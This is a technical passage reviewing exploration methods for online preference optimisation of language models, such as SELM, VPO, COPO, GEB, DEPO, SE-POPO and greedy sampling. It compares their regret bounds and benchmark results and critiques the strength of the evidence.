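The main experiments for the two methods are directly comparable. Both start with Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model without preference training, and run one round of standard DPO. Both then use UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, with the 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model PairRM as the oracle. Cen and colleagues took their DPO results and training settings from the SELM paper. MT-Bench, in the last column, scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

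| Method | AlpacaEval 2, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MT-Bench, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 | 7.46 |
| SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 | 7.61 |
| VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 | 7.61 |

On Zephyr, SELM leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 only in the third round, by 2.1 points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its final lead is 1.5 points, 34.67 against 33.17, although DPO had reached 33.91 a round earlier. Xie and colleagues found that changing the random seed can move such win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either lead. SELM's average over six academic benchmarks is 0.5 points above DPO's on Zephyr and 0.2 above on Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that setting the weight of the exploration term, α, to 0.0001 gave almost the same behaviour as DPO, and that large values made SELM less effective.

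The VPO paper highlights its score of 22.53, which comes from the first round. After three rounds VPO is 0.04 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.15 ahead on MT-Bench, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer either. (The second-round scores of SELM and VPO are identical, down to an uncorrected win rate of 18.78.)

VPO did better in other tests. On a summarisation task with a small PaLM 2 model, its win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's during training but ended higher. Of the two exploration weights tried, 0.01 and 0.1, the larger did better in direct comparisons with online DPO. In a simulated bandit with ten options, averaged over 50 runs, VPO had slightly more regret than a method without exploration for the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. Exploration should produce this pattern of worse early results and better later ones, but three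 rounds of language-model training may be too few for it to appear.

### COPO: rewarding responses with low counts

SELM and VPO never check which responses the oracle has already seen. COPO, or count-based online preference optimisation, does. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, maximise

−(DPO loss) + α · average over y from π of 1 / √(N(x, y) + λ)

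Here N(x, y) is the number of times response y has appeared for prompt x in the collected data, and λ is a small constant. With λ = 1, a new response gets a bonus of 1, and one that has appeared 99 times gets 0.1. The term raises the probability of responses with above-average bonuses and lowers the probability of the rest. If every response is equally new, the term has no net effect.

Because long responses almost never repeat, COPO estimates a *pseudo-count* with a small network on top of the language model. It labels each stored response with a random string of +1s and −1s, or coin flips, and trains the network to predict them. The network can learn the flips for a response that occurs once, but if a response occurs often, its flips differ between occurrences and the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average of N flips has an expected square of 1/N, so COPO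 can estimate the count from the size of the prediction. Similar responses share counts because they produce similar inputs to the network.

COPO averages its bonus over the current model's own responses, so during gradient training its effect on a response is proportional to the probability the model already gives that response. A response that the model writes once in 22,000 attempts will rarely be sampled, however large its bonus. COPO is therefore better suited to spreading probability among responses the model can already write than to finding the very rare ones in the worst-case examples for passive sampling.

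The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear in d known features. Total regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, with a factor that is exponential in the size of the reward parameters but not in 1/β. This dependence on β is better than in VPO's bound. But the theorem covers a bonus computed from the features of past comparisons. Bai and colleagues connect this bonus to counts only when every prompt-response pair has its own feature, which makes d the number of possible pairs, an extremely large number for text.

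Counts also leave out which responses were compared with each other, and this matters in preference learning. If the oracle has compared A with B 100 times and C with D 100 times, all four responses have a count of 100 and a small bonus, yet no label shows whether A is better than C.

In experiments on Zephyr and Llama-3 models, COPO improved on several online baselines in instruction following and on academic benchmarks.

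### The objection that bonuses favour familiar responses

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, October 2025) argues that earlier exploration bonuses can have the opposite of their intended effect. It calls a bonus optimistic if its upward push on a response weakens as past policies become more likely to write that response. Nobody can compute the combined probability under all past policies, so the paper uses the reference model's probability instead.

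SELM and VPO both start from a bonus equal to the highest value that any policy can reach on the regularised objective under a given reward function. Each method then fixes the zero point of the rewards.

In the earlier example, where β = 0.1 and the reference model writes A 1% of the time, a policy that copies the reference model had the same DPO loss as one that writes A 99.6% of the time, so an exploration bonus should favour the second.

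The second policy's implicit rewards are 0.46 for A and −0.54 for B. The highest value that any policy can reach with these rewards is

0.1 · ln(0.01 · e^4.6 + 0.99 · e^−5.4) = 0.1 · ln(1) = 0

For the policy that copies the reference model, both implicit rewards and the highest value are zero. The bonus is the same for every policy because each exponential equals π(y)/π_ref(y), so multiplying it by π_ref(y) and summing over responses always gives 1. More generally, under the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus gives the same policies as plain DPO (Lemma 3.1).

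The result is worse when another distance measure replaces the usual KL divergence. Two alternatives are the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's, and the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities. The table gives the bonus for the same two policies, without constant factors and offsets.

| Regulariser | Bonus, averaged over π_ref | Copy of the reference | Writes A 99.6% of the time |
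|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | constant | 0 | 0 |
| Hellinger distance | √(π/π_ref) | 1 | 0.17 |
| Forward KL | log(π/π_ref) | 0 | −5.30 |
| Usual KL with SELM's zero point | −log(π/π_ref) | 0 | 5.30 |

With the Hellinger distance or forward KL, the bonus favours copying the reference model. Theorem 3.3 extends this to a wider family of divergences, for which the bonus alone is highest when the policy matches the reference exactly. The paper's abstract also describes a bias towards familiar responses under the usual KL divergence, but Lemma 3.1 shows only that the bonus has no effect in that case.

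The last row is what SELM actually uses, and it strongly favours the exploring policy. Setting the reference model's average reward to zero turns a constant that has no effect into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. VPO does the same when its calibration distribution is the reference model. The objection applies only to a simplified formula that omits this step. Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They show that the terms SELM, XPO and VPO use in practice meet their condition for optimism, but describe these terms as adaptations that happen to work under KL and don't extend to other divergences. They also point out that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero.

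The objection applies less to XPO, which isn't derived from this bonus. Its term contains the log-probabilities of reference responses directly, and its Theorem 3.1 bounds the shortfall of the resulting policies. If the term pulled the model back towards the reference strongly enough to stop it finding better responses, that bound would be false, and Li and colleagues identify no error in the proof. They criticise XPO because its central equation depends on the logarithm in the usual KL divergence. A different divergence needs a different derivation, but the guarantee still holds for the objective XPO was designed for.

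### The corrected bonus and its results

The proposed correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), makes the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model in a way that cancels the pull towards it. Under the usual KL divergence it takes a simple form:

bonus = average over y from π_ref of u(π(y|x))

where u is a function that falls as π(y|x) rises. The three versions that Li and colleagues tested use −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), leaving out constants. Choosing −log π gives the term in SELM and XPO. Theorem 4.2 proves that the bonus is optimistic, by the definition above, for the whole family from forward to usual KL. When u depends only on π, it needs to be strictly decreasing and to stay above a threshold that depends on the divergence. The theorem establishes the direction of the push and contains no bound on regret or on the number of labels, so under the usual KL divergence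 XPO has the stronger guarantee.

The experiments ran for three rounds on two models and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the usual KL divergence.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.71 to 81.00 | 74.34 to 74.98 |

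Each earlier bonus beats DPO on one model and loses to it on the other, and VPO's lead on Mistral is only 0.15 points. All three versions of GEB beat DPO on both models. Over five repeated runs, GEB averaged 79.6 to 80.6 on Mistral against DPO's 77.5, and 73.9 to 74.6 on Llama against 72.9, with standard deviations of about 1 point. The repeats didn't include SELM, XPO or VPO, so GEB's lead over them comes from single runs and is often small enough to be noise.

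The experiments also support the argument about other divergences. With the Hellinger distance or forward KL, the uncorrected bonus scored below plain DPO in three of four cases. The worst case was Mistral with forward KL, where it scored 47.5 and DPO scored 51.1.

Part of GEB's gain could come from a heavier penalty on losing responses. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, which they say SELM and VPO also do, so it lowers the probability of responses that the DPO loss already makes less likely. On Mistral, the version with −π scored 81.00 when applied only to rejected responses and 79.78 when applied to all responses. The generated text was also barely more diverse under GEB, with 84.2% to 84.5% of four-word sequences distinct, compared with 84.2% under DPO.

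In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested GEB where exploration should matter most. From a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, they removed the 5,000 or so that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They then measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench this rate was 57.8% with DPO and between 64.6% and 65.8% with GEB. On AIME 2025, a competition paper, it was 23.2% with DPO and between 28.2% and 29.5% with GEB. These gains are much larger than those on chat, and the design comes closer to testing the theory than XPO's own experiment did. But every training pair contained one correct and one wrong answer, so a problem contributed nothing until sampling had produced a correct answer. The experiment also did not compare GEB with SELM, XPO or VPO.

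### DEPO: a bonus based on past comparisons

GEB treats a response as new if the reference model rarely generates it, which only roughly indicates whether the oracle has judged anything similar. Data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation (DEPO), the 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, addresses this directly by keeping a record of past comparisons. The record includes what each response was compared with, so DEPO also avoids the weakness of COPO's counts, which omit this.

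In DEPO's formula, ψ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, which are a frozen model's internal activations, averaged over each response and compressed to 512 numbers. The uncertainty about a pair is

b = c · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + sum of ψψᵀ over past comparisons

The matrix V records past comparisons. In the earlier example, where A was compared with B and C with D, the pair A and C would still have a high b if its feature difference were unlike those of the other two pairs.

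In the theoretical version, the training objective adds α times the average of σ(β · m + b), where m is log(π/π_ref) for a response from the model in training minus the same quantity for a response from a second policy, the sampler. The sigmoid gives an optimistic estimate of the chance that the model's response beats the sampler's. The model can raise this estimate by writing responses that look better than the sampler's, or responses for which that comparison is uncertain.

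The regret bound concerns the probability of winning comparisons instead of the reward. It contains a term for exploration that depends on γ, the least coverage that a new comparison adds on average in any direction of the feature space:

varied data: e^O(S) · √d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²)

worst case: e^O(S) · d · √T

S limits the size of the reward parameters, and both bounds omit logarithms. The first bound depends on the data, but under the paper's assumptions it is never tighter than the worst-case bound, which requires no assumption about variety. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present it as an improvement for tasks with varied data. Each ψ has a length of at most 1, so the average coverage in all d directions adds up to at most 1, and the smallest share γ can't exceed 1/d. Even in the best case, γ = 1/d, the term √d · √(T/γ) equals the worst-case rate, d√T, and the bound also includes a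 1/γ² term.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DEPO had the best chat results after three rounds. A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems, where the preferred program in each pair was the one that passed more tests. The baselines include POPO, the method underlying SE-POPO, which uses a similar sigmoid bonus without b. The in-domain column gives win rates against the starting model on prompts like those in training.

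| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | In-domain win rate | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.14 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.13 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.56 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO's lead over POPO on AlpacaEval 2 is about twice the reported margins of 0.6 to 0.7 points. The code results have no reported margins, but DEPO's leads of about 4 points on easy and medium problems are the largest in the comparison. DEPO's comparisons were also somewhat more varied. They scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means an even spread across all feature directions, against 0.77 for POPO and 0.73 for DPO.

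It is harder to explain how b could have produced these gains. To avoid generating new responses during training, the practical version evaluates the bonus only on stored comparisons. For a stored pair, b is a fixed number that the model can't change by generating a different response. It affects training only by shifting the input to the sigmoid, which changes the size of that pair's gradient. The default setting scales b to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the gradient by at most about 2%. The printed formula for the practical version also raises the probability of the sampler's response, while the theoretical bonus lowers it, though this may be a misprint.

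Zhang and colleagues varied the scale of b between 0.01 and 0.1 and found 0.02 best, but didn't report a run with b set to zero. Such a run would show whether the improvement comes from the record of past comparisons or from the rest of the training objective.

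## SE-POPO: avoiding bounds that grow exponentially

XPO's error bound contains the factor e^(2R), where R is the difference between the best and worst possible rewards. Solving for the number of labels squares this factor, so the label count grows as e^(4R), a factor of about 490 million at R = 5. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose SE-POPO and prove that its label count grows as a power of R. Xie and colleagues had posed this as an open problem in the XPO paper.

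A reward range of 5 is not unusual. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it means the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues give questions with a single correct answer as the typical case.

### Why the reward range enters exponentially

The learner has to estimate rewards from labels that carry information about win probabilities. This is easy when two responses are almost evenly matched, because raising the reward gap from 0 to 1 moves the win probability from 50% to 73%. Raising the gap from 5 to 6 moves it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The slope of win probability against reward gap is roughly e^(−R) at a gap of R, so an error in the estimated win probability can become an error about e^R times as large in the reward.

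| Reward range R | Best response beats worst | Labels needed to measure that gap, relative to an even match | e^(4R) | R⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 55 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 | 3,000 | 128 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 163,000 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 | 490 million | 78,125 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |

The third column is a direct calculation for a single pair of responses, and it grows only as e^R. Most of the 490 million therefore comes from the method of proof. Standard proofs give e^(2R) instead of e^R because they don't account for one-sided comparisons being less noisy, and XPO's bound is looser still. But some exponential growth is real for a learner that always compares against a weak reference model, as in Li and Yan's example.

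### Optimism about winning

SE-POPO has an inner loop called POPO. Earlier exploration bonuses favour hypotheses under which the best achievable reward is high. POPO's bonus favours hypotheses under which the model would often beat a fixed comparison policy, the *sampler*. It maximises

−(DPO loss) + α · average of σ( β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] )

where y comes from the model in training and y′ from the sampler. Suppose two hypotheses fit the labels equally well, and the best response is 5 units better than the sampler's under one and 6 units better under the other. A reward-based bonus differs by about a full unit between them (when β is small), while POPO's differs by 0.004. POPO's bonus therefore gives little weight to a distinction that comparisons with this sampler could hardly settle.

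The matching measure of performance is *preference regret*, which in each round is the best response's win rate against the sampler minus the model's own. Chen and colleagues prove that POPO's total preference regret over T rounds is of order √(dT), ignoring logarithms and a term proportional to β, where d is the number of features that describe a pair. The bound has no exponential factor. POPO alone would be enough for a developer who only wants to beat a particular strong opponent.

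### Replacing the sampler as the model improves

A high win rate against a weak sampler doesn't guarantee a high reward, so SE-POPO keeps replacing the sampler:

1. Use the reference model as the first sampler.
2. Run POPO for T rounds. In each round, the current model writes one response and the sampler writes the other. The oracle labels the pair, and POPO retrains the model on the pairs from this run.
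3. Make a random mixture of the run's policies the new sampler, and start POPO again from the reference model.
4. After about R runs, return the mixture from the last one.

Suppose the best response has a reward 5 units higher than the reference model's, and each run gets within 5 percentage points of the best possible win rate against its sampler. For simplicity, assume each policy always gives the same response. The best response beats the reference model 99.3% of the time, so the first run produces a policy that wins 94.3% of the time. Its reward is therefore 2.8 units above the reference model's, which leaves a shortfall of 2.2. This policy becomes the sampler for the second run. The best response beats it 90% of the time, so the second run produces a policy that wins 85% of the time, and the shortfall drops to about 0.5. A third run reduces it to about 0.2.

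Getting equally close using only comparisons with the reference model would require estimating win rates to within 0.15 percentage points instead of 5. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so this would take about a thousand times as many labels as one of the three runs.

Lemma 4.1 formalises this argument. If a response is at most 1 unit better than the sampler's, its reward shortfall is at most 20R times its preference shortfall. Such a response beats the sampler's at most about 73% of the time. If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by enough to satisfy the inequality, because no reward shortfall can exceed R. If the best response wins less than 80% of the time, either both comparisons lie in the steep part of the curve, where win rates and rewards change together, or they are so far apart that the difference in win rate is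 again large.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 4.5 states that SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of labels of order

d · R⁷ · log|𝓡| / ε²

where 𝓡 is a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. The bound ignores logarithms in the other quantities. One factor of R comes from the number of runs and the other six from the length of each run. At R = 5 the factor R⁷ is 78,125, but with d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the whole expression already exceeds 78 million before log|𝓡|. Like XPO's bound, it describes growth and doesn't give a usable label budget.

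SE-POPO's theorem measures the shortfall in reward alone, whereas XPO's also includes a KL penalty. The two objectives agree only if β, the penalty's weight, shrinks faster than 1/√T, which is 0.001 at a million rounds. SE-POPO's theorem therefore covers a setting where almost nothing keeps the model near its reference.

The assumption behind d matters more. Chen and colleagues require the win probability, rather than the reward, to be linear in d features of the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, so features that make rewards linear don't generally make probabilities linear. Giving every pair its own feature would satisfy the assumption but, as with COPO, make d enormous. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity but doesn't bound how that measure grows with R. If it grows exponentially, so does the label count. Zhang and colleagues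 assume linear rewards instead, and their DEPO bound has an exponential factor, which suggests this concern is real. SE-POPO removes the exponential factor when d stays moderate as R grows, but it is unclear how many language tasks meet that condition.

### How close the tested version is to XPO

POPO's full bonus requires new responses from the model throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They therefore drop y and keep only the sampler's response:

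α · average over y′ of σ( −β log [π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] )

They prove that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the guarantee still holds when β is small. However, the remaining term looks much like XPO's. Both lower the probability of a comparison response, and the sigmoid is nearly linear around zero. At β = 0.1, the sigmoid's slope falls by only about a fifth after training has made a response 22,000 times less likely.

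In the experiments, both methods also drew their comparison responses from the current model. SE-POPO's term was therefore close to XPO's with a different weight, as long as probabilities stayed within that range. After tuning, α was 0.1 for SE-POPO and 0.001 for XPO in the first round. With the factors of β and the sigmoid's slope included, the gradient of SE-POPO's term with respect to a log-probability initially had a size of 0.0025, 2.5 times XPO's. The values of α in the search differed by factors of ten, so XPO was never tested at that strength.

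Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-SFT and ran three rounds on UltraFeedback prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the oracle. The first two columns show win rates against the starting model, judged by the oracle. The first column covers prompts like those in training, and the second covers AlpacaEval's prompts. The last two columns show results from outside judges.

| Method, round 3 | Training-style prompts | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
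|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4 | 91.3 | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 91.8 | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO leads in every column. It beats XPO by 0.3 points on training-style prompts and 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, but these gaps are again smaller than a change of random seed can produce. Chen and colleagues also chose α based on AlpacaEval results. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO scores highest on four, XPO on three and DPO on two. SE-POPO's 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2 is slightly above the 39.3 listed for Llama-3-405B-Instruct, a model about 50 times its size, which is a reason not to treat this benchmark as a measure of general ability.

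On AlpacaEval 2, the DEPO paper's averages for DPO, XPO and POPO are all within 0.04 points of the scores from Chen and colleagues. Separate training runs would rarely agree so closely, so these figures are weak evidence of independent replication.

### Do the experiments test skewed preferences?

The main comparison doesn't test the effect of replacing the sampler, because the DPO and XPO baselines also drew both responses from the current model. Chen and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment by running iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current model and once with the second response from the original reference model. After three rounds, the win rates against the starting model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4% respectively, but the average reward was −0.02 in the first run and −2.63 in the second. (The printed table appears to swap these two averages, but the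 text and the main results support this order.) This is the saturation that the theory describes, in which comparisons with a weak opponent do little to improve a model that already beats it nine times in ten.

No experiment varied the reward range or trained on questions with a single correct answer, so the difference between polynomial and exponential growth remains untested. The DEPO paper's programming experiment comes closest, because test results decide every label, which makes preferences as skewed as they can be. POPO scored 0.2 points below XPO at each difficulty level in that experiment. The gap is too small to favour XPO, but POPO did not show the advantage that the theory suggests it should have.

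### Preferences that no reward function describes

SE-POPO still assumes that each response has a reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Two 2026 papers drop that assumption and look for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Both focus on the exponential dependence on 1/β.

Nan and colleagues analyse a standard iterative method called INPO. In their worst case at β = 0.01, INPO has a probability of at least one half of making no real progress for 9 billion samples. The explorer policy in their own method, ENPO, looks for responses on which the current model and some alternative policy disagree most, relative to how tightly past comparisons constrain that disagreement.

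ENPO's guarantee bounds the *duality gap*, which measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against the policy, including KL penalties. The average gap shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, with a power of 1/β in place of the factor e^(1/β). The theorem assumes a finite policy class that contains the solution and nearly every intermediate update. It also assumes that ENPO can search the whole class for the best explorer.

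The result is much less attractive when measured in labels instead of rounds. The opponent changes each round, so ENPO needs every stored response judged again against fresh samples from the current model. Under the theorem's schedule, 100 rounds take about 26 million labels. Halving the gap takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size. A second version, BENPO, achieves total regret that grows only as log T, with a factor of 1/β, but it must solve a two-player game exactly in every round.

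The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each setting and reported average win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored 34.8% and XPO scored 47.1%. At the default step size, INPO scored 53.7% and DENPO 52.0%, so exploration brought no gain. With a step size eight times larger and a smaller β, DENPO rose to 58.3% while INPO fell to 30.2%.

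DENPO's advantage is therefore that it tolerates larger updates. This comparison doesn't show whether that comes from exploration or from the likelihood term that stabilises training. INPO gained 19 points in three rounds at its default β of 0.0025, where the worst-case example would take more than 10⁴² samples, so real models evidently don't resemble that example. The oracle was a reward model that scores each response separately. Such scores can't produce cyclic preferences, so the experiment didn't test the kind of preference the theory was built for.

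Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume more structure. They describe each response by a feature vector φ and set

P(y₁ beats y₂) = μ( φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂ )

where μ is an S-shaped curve such as σ, and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. Swapping the two responses then turns a 93% chance of winning into 7%. The model can represent cycles. Place three responses at equal angles on a circle, let Θ multiply the sine of the angle between two responses by 3, and each one beats the next 93% of the time.

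Their main result is that the policy's gap against its worst opponent is proportional to the *square* of the error in the estimate of Θ, so halving the error cuts the gap to a quarter. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, of which the KL divergence is one example. It leads to a total regret of order

(1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)² / (κ · C_min)

for a learner whose first response comes from the best policy under the current estimate. An earlier bound for this kind of learner, from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), grows as e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the change is from about 22,000 to 10. Nan and colleagues list the bound from Lee and colleagues among those that are exponential in 1/β, but this theorem has only the linear factor.

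The improvement depends on C_min, which measures how well a given exploration policy covers every direction of the feature space. The learner draws its second response from that policy in every round, so the theorem assumes that much of the exploration problem is already solved. Even with ideal coverage, C_min is at most 1/d, which makes the bound grow as d⁵. With the 512 features that DEPO uses, d⁵ is about 35 trillion. The regret also includes only the first response, so poor exploratory responses don't increase it. This suits paid annotation better than a live service.

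The other new factor, κ, is the smallest slope μ can have. For the logistic curve with scores up to S, 1/κ grows as e^S and is about 150 when S = 5. The bound therefore still grows exponentially with how one-sided preferences can be, which is the dependence SE-POPO was designed to remove.

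## Greedy sampling: guarantees without deliberate exploration

An exploration bonus may be unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (NeurIPS 2025), Wu and colleagues study a learner that repeatedly fits rewards to the labels and adopts the best policy for those rewards. They prove that its total regret on the KL-regularised objective grows as log T over T rounds, more slowly than the √T in the guarantees for XPO, SELM and VPO. However, the bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially as β shrinks.

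"Greedy" doesn't mean that the learner always writes the top-scoring response. It treats its current reward estimate as correct, but the best policy under a KL penalty is still random. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model.
2. Ask the oracle which it prefers.
3. From a finite class of reward functions, pick the one that makes all the labels so far most probable.
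4. Adopt the best policy for that reward function.

DPO performs steps 3 and 4 at once, so this is essentially XPO with its exploration term switched off.

### Why every candidate policy stays near the reference model

The proof relies on the closed-form solution for the best policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. For any reward function r in that range, the best policy satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

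The numerator lies between 1 and e^(R/β). Z(x) is the average of the same exponential over the reference model's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

e^(−R/β) ≤ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ e^(R/β)

These limits hold even when the estimated reward function is wrong. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner with a bad estimate can stop trying the best option altogether. Here, no estimate can make a response more than e^(R/β) times rarer than under the reference model, so the learner always has some chance of trying it. With R = 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

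### From bounded ratios to logarithmic regret

The KL penalty also limits the regret caused by small errors in the estimated rewards. The best policy changes smoothly with the rewards, and the objective is flat around its maximum, so the regret of one round is at most 1/β times the average *squared* error in the estimated reward differences. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret can be proportional to the error itself. After t labels, the error is typically of order 1/√t, so the sum of the errors over T rounds grows like √T, while the sum of their squares grows like log T. If the errors are exactly 1/√t, these sums are about 200 and 10 after 10,000 rounds.

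The squared error has to be small on responses from a policy between the learner's and the best one, but the labels cover responses the learner generated. Because the ratio is bounded, each candidate policy gives a response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's when R = 1, so any two candidates' probabilities are within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. The average squared error on the intermediate policy's responses is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the average on the collected ones.

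Theorem 2 covers Bradley-Terry preferences with R = 1. According to its proof, with probability at least 1 − δ,

total regret ≤ (4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d · log(N·T/δ)

N is the number of reward functions in the class, which must include the true one. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures how often a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. For K unrelated responses, d is about K, ignoring logarithms. The theorem in the main text has a factor of e^(1/β), but the derivation in the appendix gives the larger factor above. For rewards between 0 and R, the same argument gives e^(2R/β), along with a factor of roughly e^(2R) because win probabilities barely change with the reward gap once the gap is large.

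Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for preferences that no reward function describes, which they report as the first such result. The constant in that proof grows as e^(9/β).

Their offline theorem shows how little the guarantee depends on what the learner does. If the reference model writes every response in a fixed dataset, a single greedy fit comes within ε of the best policy after about

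(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε

labels. This learner collects no data of its own, yet its bound has the same exponential factor. Both guarantees come from the closeness of all candidate policies to the reference model.

### Earlier bounds that used optimism

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved logarithmic regret for an optimistic method, KL-UCB. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response, which is larger where reward functions that agree on past data still disagree. It then adopts the best policy for the inflated rewards. Its regret is of order

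(1/β) · d · log(N·T)

KL-UCB doesn't need data that already covers the relevant responses, unlike an earlier method with a similarly fast rate. Its proof assumes that the learner observes numerical rewards, but Zhao and colleagues say the result extends readily to preferences.

The optimistic bound grows only linearly in 1/β, but greedy sampling avoids computing the bonus, which requires a search over pairs of reward functions and is impractical for large networks.

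For K unrelated responses with numerical rewards, optimism is close to the best any method can do. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on regret that nearly match. Regret grows as √(K·T) for about the first K/β² rounds and logarithmically after that. With 1,000 responses, the change comes after about 100,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 10 million at β = 0.01.

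Greedy sampling can have the better bound when β is large. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from its guarantee. For numerical rewards, their bound is of order

(1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(N·T/δ)

and they prove related results for preferences. Ignoring logarithms, this is smaller than the optimistic bound when e^(2/β) is less than d. At β = 1, a d of 8 is enough. At β = 0.1, d would have to exceed 485 million, which is conceivable for text only if responses share few useful features.

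### Why this doesn't contradict the failure of passive sampling

Proposition 2.1 in the XPO paper shows that online DPO can go ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds without finding a good policy. The table compares this number of rounds with the constants in the logarithmic bounds, for rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds also include d and logarithms, and the optimistic bound omits a fixed constant.

| β | Largest ratio to the reference | Greedy constant | Optimistic constant | Wait in Proposition 2.1 |
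|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | 1 | does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 53 billion | 10 | does not apply |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 8 × 10⁸⁹ | 100 | 134,000 rounds |

The example behind Proposition 2.1 satisfies the assumptions of the greedy theorem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and its two candidate policies correspond to a finite class of reward functions that includes the true one. At β = 0.01, the learner loses at least 1/8 in each of 134,000 rounds, or about 16,800 in total. The greedy bound on this loss is 8 × 10⁸⁹ times d and a logarithmic factor. For any fixed β, the theorem guarantees that regret eventually grows slowly, but it doesn't rule out an enormous loss first.

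Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, while greedy sampling draws one of them from the reference model. This difference doesn't help in the example, because the current policy is the reference model until the better response appears, so both schemes draw their pairs in the same way until then. Greedy sampling therefore gets stuck for just as long as online DPO, provided that ties between equally good fits go to the reference model, as they do in the original proof.

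Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example partly answers this by showing that some exponential dependence on 1/β is unavoidable for their algorithm. A small change to the example makes the effect stronger. Suppose the better response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reference model writes the better one with probability e^(−1/(2β)). With constant probability, the learner then loses about ½ per round for ½ · e^(1/(2β)) rounds, which is 74 rounds at β = 0.1 and 2.6 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01.

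Drawing one response from the reference model helps correct a misleading estimate. Suppose the reference model writes A 1% of the time, β is 0.1, and a few unlucky labels make A seem worth 1 less than B. The current policy will then write A about once in 2.2 million attempts. Two draws from that policy would almost never produce the comparison that could correct the mistake, but a draw from the reference model still produces A in 1% of rounds.

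The greedy guarantee is informative when β is at least about as large as the reward range, but only after many rounds. With β = 1, d = 10, 1,000 candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on total regret is larger than the number of rounds until about round 16,000.

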